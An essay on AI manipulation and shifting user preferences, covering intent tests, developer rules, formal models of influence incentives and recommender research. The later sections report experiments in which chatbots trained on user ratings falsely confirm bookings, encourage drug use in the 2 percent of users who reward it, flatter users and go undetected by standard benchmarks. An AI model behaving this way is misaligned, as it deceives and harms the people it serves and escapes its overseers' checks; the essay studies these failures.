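Intent is the most difficult of the four marks to apply to software. We can at least imagine a salesman admitting why he flatters a customer. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, a definition that avoids any claim about its inner life. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A recommender that tries things at random may once show a grieving widow an advertisement for a dating site, but a recommender that reliably finds the newly bereaved is different.

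Several researchers have tried to make intent testable. Hal Ashton's simplest definition of intent, modelled on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An auditor could test this by changing the effects. If the system stopped flattering users once flattery no longer won their approval, it had probably been flattering them to win approval.

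This reading doesn't require consciousness, and it suits a chess program well because an auditor can inspect the program's goal and forecasts. A language model's forecasts, if it makes any, are implicit in billions of parameters, so an auditor cannot easily establish what the model predicted. Its internal categories may not match human ones either. A feed might have no category for "this user is tired", only some combination of the hour, scrolling speed and length of pauses. An auditor might therefore find no plan to exploit tiredness, even if the feed exploited it every night.

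Another difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the system. Suppose an operator retrains a feed's model every day. Between retrainings the model is fixed, so it would keep showing a kind of clip even if those clips stopped holding people's attention. After retraining, it would switch to something else. Only if we count the retraining as part of the system does its behavior change with its effects, as the test requires. Carroll and colleagues raise the related worry that companies may select for long-term manipulation when they repeatedly adjust a recommender and keep whatever earns the most, even if no version of the model plans beyond the next click.

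Human intent is less clear than this contrast suggests. Marcia Baron argues that a person manipulates if she aims to get her way and is reckless about how, even if she doesn't realize it. Michael Klenk requires even less, only that the influencer disregard whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. A system trained only on approval fits this description rather well, because its training doesn't distinguish approval won by good reasons from approval won by charm. The standard of carelessness can also apply to the system's designers, who can certainly be careless. Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

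### A nagging coach, a late-night feed and a flattering chatbot

Three invented cases show how much the answer depends on the account of manipulation used. In the first, a woman asks a fitness assistant to nag her out of bed on Tuesdays and Thursdays. It sends up to five messages, reminds her that she promised, and stops when she tells it to.

The second case is a video feed trained to maximize watch time. One of its users, a student, usually puts his phone down after ten minutes, but after 11 at night he is tired and keeps watching. The feed has come to show him its most gripping clips at that time. Nobody at the company decided this or knows about it.

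In the third, a cook tells a chatbot that he will put his savings into a restaurant on a street where three have closed within a year. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out. The sycophantic GPT-4o update led to similar responses on a large scale. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the update's reward for thumbs-up ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

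| | Nagging coach | Late-night feed | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Partly |
| Subverted reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No, unless it exaggerates | Arguably, through attention | Yes, if the chatbot "knows better" |
| Incentive | If training rewards completed runs | Yes | If training rewards approval |
| Intent | Yes, at her request | Disputed | Uncertain |
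| Covertness | Low | High | Medium |
| Harm | Probably none | Lost sleep | Perhaps his savings |

The coach is not manipulative on any of these accounts, even though it has an incentive and acts with something like intent. This is a good reason not to treat incentive and intent as sufficient for manipulation. On a theory that counts any pressure short of coercion as manipulative, the coach's pressure would be too. Noggle's later theory gives a better answer by distinguishing the teenager's nagging, which makes his mother act against her judgement, from the coach's, which helps the woman act on hers.

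She agreed to reminders, however, not to whatever would get her running. If the assistant learned from her responses that messages about her weight got her up fastest, and sent more of them, by March she might be running because she felt ashamed. She would still see every message and be getting fitter, but she could not see why the messages had changed. Her request in January is weak evidence that she would accept this.

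The accounts mostly agree about the feed, but for different reasons, which lead to different remedies. If the wrong is that the influence is hidden, the company could fix it with a notice saying that the feed shows more gripping clips late at night, though the student would still be tired. If the wrong is that the feed exploits a moment when he responds badly to his reasons for sleeping, the company ought to change the feed itself. The trickery account fits less well, since the clips are what they appear to be and he believes nothing false about them. To apply it, one has to say that his attention has gone to the wrong thing, or use Noggle's later theory, on which the mistake is watching until two against his better judgement.

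Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a manipulator with a purpose will hesitate to call the feed manipulative, because nobody chose its timing. The encyclopedia entry mentions philosophers who say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". This may be the right description, but it makes little difference to the student, and a company could use it to avoid responsibility. Accounts based on carelessness seem more useful here, because the operator rewarded watch time, knew that people get tired, and did not check whether the feed exploited this.

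It is hard to tell whether the chatbot is manipulating the cook or is just bad at judging restaurants. One test is to present the same plan as a stranger's, or as one the cook dislikes. If the chatbot then warns about the three closed restaurants, its praise depended on the cook's feelings and not on the plan. The influence isn't hidden in the ordinary sense, since the cook can see the praise, but he takes it for an assessment and can't see that it would have been different for somebody else. This comes close to what Claudia Mills calls manipulation, which is offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Her definition also requires that the manipulator know the reasons are bad, and even a clear test result would not quite establish that, because a learned habit of agreeing with people would produce the same result.

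### What developers' own rules forbid

Developers have had to take positions on these questions because they publish rules for how their assistants should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version of its rules, the *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October 29, 2026 version with its predecessor and found these "red lines" unchanged. They concern what people do with a model, such as running a campaign to mislead voters. The flattering chatbot is a different case because nobody is using it against the cook.

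In its earlier post *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI says the model should avoid "steering users with an agenda". This rule is closest to the version of the hidden-influence account that stresses hidden objectives. The late-night feed and the flattering chatbot show the rule's limit, because neither needs an agenda beyond getting the user to watch for another minute or give another thumbs-up.

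The 2026 revision of OpenAI's model guidelines makes human agency one of five central values. Models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may consider that she once said she wanted predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. This requirement directly addresses covert influence in the situation where a model's memory makes it easiest.

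Another rule is relevant to the cook. Users may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rule is closer to the accounts based on reasons, because it concerns what produces the answer, whether or not the user notices. The same revision removes most of the detailed guidance on style and treats a user's feedback and context as evidence of how she likes the model to reply. The two rules may be hard to apply separately in practice. "What a bold plan" both sets a tone and judges the plan, so a model that learns from a user's reactions to be warmer could easily learn to be more approving as well.

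OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules. On the day it published them, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to the company's notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update applied to free users and those on the cheaper Go plan, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

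Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude using a set of rules called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The ban on bypassing reason belongs to the second family of accounts, and the condition on emotional appeals is very close to Noggle's standard for emotions. That condition would allow a doctor's frightening but true warning about smoking. *Claude's Constitution* also treats covertness as a warning sign. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is a sensible use of covertness, but it would miss a habit of flattery that the model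 cannot detect in itself.

The two companies also differ on reliance. OpenAI approaches it mainly through agency, with principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers. Anthropic's guidance is more like a criterion. Claude should not foster reliance or engagement that is not in a person's real interest, and reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. But if she has said she wants to improve, doing all the work for her is not in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and also care whether she has other people to turn to.

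This criterion is easy to apply to the nagging coach, because the woman reflected before she asked. It is harder to apply to someone who has talked to an assistant every day for two years, because the assistant may have helped form the values they would reflect with.

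## If a system changes what a person wants, whose judgement of it counts?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what she wants now, but if it orders the burger, it disregards an instruction she gave for this very situation.

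*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts with this case and then makes it harder. In the harder version, developers trained the assistant to maximize users' future satisfaction, and during training, soothing people's worries about their health raised satisfaction more than encouraging them to eat well. The assistant soothes Alice, who drops the diet, eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request would be horrified. The result of a test based on whether she would approve on reflection therefore depends on which Alice does the reflecting.

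In the first version, Alice may not have changed her mind at all. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people who plan to wait for a reward often switch to an immediate one as the moment approaches. It also describes preferences as layered, with immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values that coexist and sometimes conflict. Alice can want a burger when she is hungry while her goal of getting healthier remains unchanged. Economists have often favoured explanations that don't require tastes to change. In 1955 Robert Strotz showed that people with constant tastes can still abandon their own plans because of how they discount the future. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker went further and denied that differences in taste had explained any significant behaviour.

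This works less well for the second version. The soothed Alice isn't giving in to temptation, because she no longer has the goal that would make the burger a temptation.

### Wants that shrink to fit

This problem predates chatbots. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they were sour. Jon Elster, who argued for judging procedures rather than outcomes, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as the model for adaptive preferences, which people form when they adjust what they want to what they can get. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey describes the typical case as scaling back our desires to match what is probable, or at least possible.

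Elster objected that such preferences are not autonomous, because they form without the person intending it. He contrasted them with what he called character planning, in which someone sets out to change what she wants. Alice's first request was character planning, but her later contentment, though sincere, was not something she set out to bring about.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more worried about the consequences for policy. If people adapt to hardship, those who have least may say they are fairly content, and a government that aims at satisfaction will conclude that they need little. Sen and Nussbaum would judge a society partly by what its members are actually able to do and be, which they call capabilities. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) applies the idea to young people who had decided against higher education. Some may have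 had other plans, and others may have stopped wanting something they never expected to get, but a satisfaction survey would not distinguish between the two groups.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, concludes that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. For the same reason, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a system serves them well. The listener who came to prefer folk music after weeks of hearing little else may have adapted to what her home screen offered, and a high rating from her would partly reflect that adaptation.

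Adaptive preferences are a reason to distrust some later judgements, and the philosopher Derek Parfit raised doubts about earlier ones too. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would dislike the life. The assistant therefore has to choose between helping him fulfil his greatest wish and protecting him from misery.

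Parfit discussed two relevant rules. On the present-aim theory, a rational person acts on the aims she has now and gives no special weight to those she will have later, so Derek should write poetry. On the self-interest theory, she does what will be best for her in the long run, whatever she wants now. On this theory, Derek may have reason to avoid poetry, but someone has to judge what is best for him, and that is the point in dispute. Parfit had already argued in a 1982 paper that no one can judge a life from outside time, since anyone who judges it does so at a particular moment.

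### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Using only one reward function means assuming that the user judges everything by the same standard throughout.

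Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function gives the next state of mind along with the next state of the world, so an action can change both the situation and the person judging it. An order for a burger might score −50 when Alice is worried and +20 after she has been soothed.

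A single reward function that treats Alice's state of mind as one more fact about the world still involves a choice about whose judgement counts. On the obvious reading, it scores each event by the judgement she has at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues think is a poor choice.

Another suggestion is to work out what Alice really wants beneath the changes. Methods that infer wants from behaviour make mistakes, such as concluding that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Earlier researchers proved that behaviour alone cannot, in general, separate a person's preferences from her biases. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one true set of preferences exists, and argue that nobody could identify it in practice even if it did.

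To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use as a baseline the states of mind she might pass through under a policy that always does nothing, along with their probabilities. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective is a rule for scoring whole courses of events. It creates an influence incentive if all the policies that score best under it influence her.

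This definition covers more than an incentive to influence people as a means to higher reward, because it includes side effects. If developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, its behaviour would have no aim, but its messages would probably still change the people who received them. The definition also applies whether or not the influence is bad.

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. If such a policy exists, it is a natural choice, but otherwise somebody has to decide whose judgement to use.

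### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts with a low opinion of conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original view. With his original view, Bob scores being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a believer, he scores them at +100 and −100 respectively.

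Both versions of Bob have preferences about every step, including those at which Bob is in the other state of mind. Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops believing.

| Policy | Who judges | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show | Bob as he is at each step | 0 | 100 |
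| Always show | Original Bob | −200 | −300 |
| Always show | Changed Bob | 200 | 300 |
| Do nothing | Bob as he is at each step | 20 | 30 |
| Do nothing | Original Bob | 20 | 30 |
| Do nothing | Changed Bob | −200 | −300 |

If the system counts Bob's judgement at each moment, the first step scores −100, because Bob hasn't yet changed when he sees the first video. Each later step scores 100, because he has. Over two steps, showing him the videos totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, although by Bob's original judgement showing him the videos would total −300. In general, always showing the videos scores 100(H − 2) over H steps and doing nothing scores 10H, so showing them scores higher whenever H is more than about 2.2. From three steps on, the best-scoring policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

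Changing Bob's scores wouldn't settle whose judgement counts. One could argue that if the original Bob would hate to become a believer, he should score the first video at −1,000 or lower, enough to outweigh everything that comes later. But if he may adjust his scores to get his way, the changed Bob may raise his own in return, and the two could go on like this forever. Adding their scores together also assumes that 100 means the same to both of them, which nobody has shown.

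A second example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she scores nudges at +100, including those she gets while tired, and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with original Bob against the believer, and some would side with energized Diana against tired Diana. No formula that uses only states, actions and scores can give both verdicts, because the two cases are identical in those terms.

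Carroll and colleagues conclude from this that the mathematics may not contain the right answer. They concede that the argument depends on leaving things out of the description. This concession seems more important than they make it, because the things left out surely include what separates the two cases, which is that the believer's satisfaction, unlike Diana's, rests on false beliefs. They reply that designers could write a separate rule for each toy case, but a social media feed affects people's hobbies, holidays and politics at once, and would need one rule that worked everywhere.

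### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The names below are simplified.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at each step | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one step |
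| Initial | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in old views, or fulfil an old wish at great cost to her later |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | It gives up on helping her outgrow that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but only policies that leave the no-system baseline unchanged are allowed | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |
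| Myopic | The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | It misses later harm, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One state of mind chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Every-self | Every state of mind she could reach must find the policy at least as good as no system | One objection is enough to block help, so often nothing is allowed |

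The real-time objective can lead a system to change a person against her wishes both before and after the change, though it may sound like the most respectful objective. A recommender that plans ahead to collect clicks roughly follows it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, one version of a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence turns her into a second version, who scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences her because the second version scores both options higher.

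Using the person's final judgement is even worse, because their final self then approves or disapproves on behalf of all their earlier selves. Common ways of training chatbots on human ratings come close to this, because people rate a reply after reading it.

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences seems to remove its incentive to change them, but can give it an incentive to keep them fixed. Suppose Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences. The system will keep him one, and draw him back if he loses interest, because it serves the preferences he had as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, since he would probably repeat the beliefs the system had maintained. A therapy chatbot fitted to a new client's views could similarly preserve the unhealthy habits of thought he came to change.

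Judging a system by what the person initially wanted doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing them either. Derek's original ambition is best satisfied if he becomes a poet, so a system that serves that ambition makes him one, and in the process makes him dislike poetry. It then keeps him writing, which he now judges to be a loss of 10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues propose the every-self rule, which is the most cautious of the rules. It permits a policy only if the person, in each reachable state of mind, would rate its expected total at least as high as that of doing nothing. From the permitted policies, it picks one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. The rule allows some influence. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage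 either career. For Bob, Diana and Derek, the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

A state of mind is "reachable" if any policy could produce it, even a very bad one. A version of Alice whom only months of manipulation could create may therefore veto ordinary help, such as a recipe, that the real Alice wants today. The better a system is at changing people, the more of these hypothetical selves it could reach, and the less the rule would allow it to do. This has some appeal as a safety measure, but it is a strange reason to deny Alice such help.

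### Planning further ahead, or less far

Since Bob is safe over two steps but not over three, an obvious remedy is to train systems with short horizons, and this does prevent some influence. A system cannot learn a ten-step method of changing someone's mind if it is trained only on rewards from the next five steps. And where influencing someone lowers the reward at first, a short horizon leaves no time to make up the loss.

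Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible states of mind and a system that can, with certainty, move her permanently from the first to the second. They prove that if the system can then earn a higher average reward per step, indefinitely, than it could by leaving her unchanged, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every best policy under the real-time objective changes her. The conditions are simple, but the result is a concern for a companion app that expects to keep its users for years.

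Short horizons also cause problems. A reader clicks on a misleading headline today and trusts the site less tomorrow. A system that optimises only one step ahead favours clickbait because it measures the click but not the later loss of trust. A longer horizon would correct this. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and succeeded according to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite. But a system with a longer horizon can also find strategies that build a habit over weeks. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether live recommenders find such strategies.

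There may be no safe horizon in between, either. In another of their examples, leaving a person alone earns a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence earns a total of 4, compared with 5 for leaving her alone. Over six, it earns 10, compared with 6. Influence keeps the higher total up to a horizon of 15 steps, where the totals are 19 and 15, but not at 16, where they are 15 and 16. An engineer who tested horizons of four and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence her at either and might wrongly assume that ten was safe.

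It can even be unclear how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. The system made one choice at a time, but the prediction depended on what it would show the viewer afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if an operator keeps retraining such a model on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans for the whole session. They add that real predictions are less accurate and that real recommenders also use other rules. Still, an operator who wants a system that doesn't plan far ahead has to check what its target measures as well as how many steps it plans.

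### Helping people without a formula

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best way for a system to behave when its users' preferences change. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the failure of eight rules on a few toy examples does not prove that every other rule would fail. The comparison of Bob with Diana is more general, though it is evidence only against rules that ignore where a preference came from.

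They are less pessimistic than the result might suggest. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it. Societies also hold elections despite theorems showing that no method of combining votes satisfies every reasonable condition. An assistant might likewise behave acceptably without being optimal by any formula.

A friend of Alice's would probably remind her of what she had asked, find out whether something had changed, and give way if she still insisted the next day. He would use facts missing from the model, such as whether she has had a bad week. Whether he caused the change himself seems especially important. If he had spent the spring telling her not to worry about her health, he could hardly treat her new calm as permission to bring burgers. Her changed judgement may still be a good guide to what she wants for dinner,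 but it does little to justify his influence on her.

On this view, Alice's later request deserves a good deal of weight in the first version of the story, because the change came from her. In the second version the assistant caused the change, so her satisfaction shouldn't count in favour of the assistant or its developer.

The comparison with friends has limits. A friend who pushes too hard meets resistance from Alice and from people who know them both, but an assistant can use the same soothing approach on a million people, few of whom will discuss it with each other. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that designers know how every version of a person would judge each outcome, and that they care only about her welfare. Companies know much less, and economic pressure often conflicts with users' interests.

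### When the baseline is unjust

Several of the eight objectives treat the no-system baseline as neutral, but a person may not have developed well, or fairly, without the system. Suppose a girl's family and school have never mentioned university to her. She has no wish to go, and without the tutoring assistant she would leave school at 16, content. If the assistant describes what a physics degree involves and she becomes curious, the constrained objective forbids that description because it influenced her. The natural-shifts objective scores the change as she would have judged it if she had never heard about physics, and the every-self rule lets that version of her veto it.

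Sen and Nussbaum's objection applies to software as it does to governments. An objective that protects people's existing path also protects whatever narrowed it. Carroll and colleagues partly recognise this, since they list as a weakness that the two baseline objectives don't aim to help people improve on their natural development. But "natural" is a misleading word for that development when poverty or prejudice has limited a person's ambitions.

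Nussbaum would not leave the matter to the girl's present wishes, because she holds that some things are more central to a human life than others. Her list of central capabilities includes many that people throughout history have preferred not to grant to women. In terms of the eight objectives, this is a privileged judgement, and somebody has to write the list. It is less intrusive than it sounds if the aim is to give people options without choosing for them. An assistant can tell the girl about physics, and about what her town's electricians earn, without coaxing her towards either, but it still has to decide which options to mention and in what order.

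The baseline is also hard to define. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what a recommender shows when it "does nothing", since it has to show something. They chose the news that a site ranking by readers' votes would show, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. A different choice would change what counts as influence, and researchers would still have to estimate how real people would have developed under the chosen baseline.

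### Agreeing to be changed

Consent looks promising because it relies on what Alice wants done about her own changes of mind, rather than on the combined scores of her different selves. The formal model cannot express this directly because its reward functions score events and, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, cannot score the change from one state of mind to another. Yet Alice's first request was largely about such a change, since she expected to weaken and wanted help for when she did.

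Philosophers have proposed tests of this sort for nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. The soothed Alice and Bob the believer both pass this test. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed how the person judges, so he requires her agreement both before and after. What happened to Alice and Bob fails his test, but so does nudging Diana, who says no on the couch. The every-self rule extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and is cautious in the same way.

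Pettigrew has also suggested that a person facing such a decision take a weighted average of what her different selves want, which at least avoids giving each self a veto. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal significant progress, but they ask where the weights would come from and point out that someone who reset them at every decision might never stick to a plan.

In practice, a trainer app would ask Diana one morning whether she wants nudges in the evening. It is not obvious why her morning answer should take priority. She knows what it is like to be tired and to be energized, but Bob also knows what it is like before and after coming to believe. The difference between them may appear when each learns more. If the app tells Diana exactly what it does and why, she will probably still want the nudges. If Bob found out how the system picked his videos and looked at the evidence against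 them, his approval ought to weaken. This is the idea behind endorsement on reflection, which gives a preference authority if the person would keep it after learning how she came to have it and thinking it over calmly.

Kanwal and Tran base their proposal on a similar idea. They hold that designers cannot avoid shaping preferences, since any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and that schools and health services rightly shape them on purpose. So they would judge the path a person's preferences take. It should be coherent and based on sound knowledge, and the person should endorse it on reflection. The system's influence should stay within limits that rule out manipulation and should leave her better able to act when the future is uncertain.

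This handles the cases of Diana and the girl who discovers physics better than any of the eight objectives does. But excluding manipulation requires an account of manipulation, and philosophers do not agree on one. Relying on endorsement is also a problem, because Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often form their preferences while answering a question, and that the question's wording, the order and the form of the answer affect the result. If the assistant asks Alice whether she is happy with how her attitude to food has changed, the question itself may help produce a yes.

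Some philosophers avoid this problem by imagining a better judge. Richard Brandt described an ideal observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But no company can ask such a person what they want. The real Bob may explain away all contrary evidence as planted, and an assistant that claims to know what his ideal self would want takes a good deal of power over him.

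A user's objection to a system's influence is therefore stronger evidence that the influence was bad than her endorsement is that it was good. Suppose Alice learns that the assistant soothed her because soothed users gave higher ratings. If she is angry, that counts heavily against the assistant, but if she doesn't mind, that counts only a little in its favour, because the soothing may have made her less likely to object.

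People could set the terms themselves for changes they can foresee. In January, Alice could tell the assistant to refuse fast food on the night she asks for it, but to drop the rule if she repeats the request on two mornings in a row after rereading her reasons. She could also forbid it to reassure her about her health unless her doctor has done so. Alice could then change her mind later, but not merely because she was hungry. Bob could have made a similar rule about conspiracy videos, but only if he had known in advance that the system might make him want them.

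## Does training on users' reactions teach systems to manipulate?

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the airline's website returns an error. The traveller sees only the assistant's reply, not the error, and rates the reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The assistant might get a thumbs-up by finding another flight, by persuading her that she would rather stay at home, or by falsely telling her that it has booked the flight. If the reward depends only on her rating, all three replies earn the same reward.

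Training on users' ratings teaches a system to give whichever kind of reply most reliably scores well. If a user asks an assistant to book her another flight, it can do so only if there is one, but it can always earn a good rating by falsely confirming a booking, because she rates the reply before she gets to the airport and finds out. Rewarding approval therefore creates an incentive to influence users wherever changing them is the surest way to please them, and an incentive to deceive them wherever they can't check the reply.

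### An early warning from recommender research

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, described the problem for news recommenders, which can predict clicks better by influencing their readers as well as by learning what they like. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by getting drivers to brake.

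An incentive can exist without affecting a system's behavior. A recommender might score better by changing its readers, for example, but it won't learn to do so if training never links its recommendations to their later effects on readers. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they showed that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can make it take effect.

In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each if the program doesn't influence them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes very easy to predict. Programs passed the test under ordinary training, which corrects only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the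 worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had made their own data easier to predict were ahead by the time of each comparison, so their behavior spread, and the programs often failed the test.

The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where readers' interests drifted earlier, faster and further when the recommenders went through these rounds of selection. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed interests, so the result shows only that selection can make the drift worse. Product teams use a similar kind of selection whenever they try several versions of a chatbot on users and keep the one that does best.

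Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Another remedy is to penalize recommenders for shifting users' preferences in unsafe ways. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper co-written by Carroll, proposes predicting how a recommender would shift users' preferences before deployment. The designer specifies which shifts are safe, such as those that keep users' preferences close to what they were originally or to what they would become under random recommendations. Training then penalizes the recommender for departing from those shifts. In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe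 shifts.

Using this penalty on real people is harder because nobody can observe a preference directly. The designer has to assume how preferences produce clicks, and can test the assumption only by checking whether it predicts behaviour. The penalty also treats some path of preference change as the proper one, so it would count against the tutoring assistant that got a girl interested in physics. It isn't obvious which preferences the penalty should track in a chatbot, which can affect what people think about almost anything, whereas a recommender affects what they want from a catalogue.

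### A chatbot trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled them good or bad according to the ratings, and trained the chatbot on the labelled conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

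The failed booking was one of four kinds of task. In another, a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as going back to a drug, and rated replies highly if they supported it. In the third, users asked political questions and liked replies that agreed with them. In the fourth, a hesitant user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tried it, she enjoyed it and so rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

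The original model behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds of training it behaved harmfully in all four tasks. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical advice. The political chatbot agreed with extreme views, and the advice chatbot left out the risks. The booking assistant falsely confirmed bookings or asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Google's larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

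In these runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy task with as few as 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement and the rest preferring sound advice. The background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave good advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2 percent. It still did this when the notes no longer described these users as gullible.

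A calculation with invented scores shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a reply scores 1 if it pleases the user and −1 if it does not, and that 98 users in 100 want honest advice while two want encouragement. A system that is honest with everyone averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A system that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it wants averages 1. Exploiting the two vulnerable users therefore raises the average by only 0.04, but the reward includes no penalty for it.

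Standard tests missed most of this. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. The researchers also had one model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies by saying they were for the user's own good, even when the user's notes made that hard to support. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of intent.

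### Why the safeguards gave mixed results

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly declined. But the models scored better on the public benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a plain instruction, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

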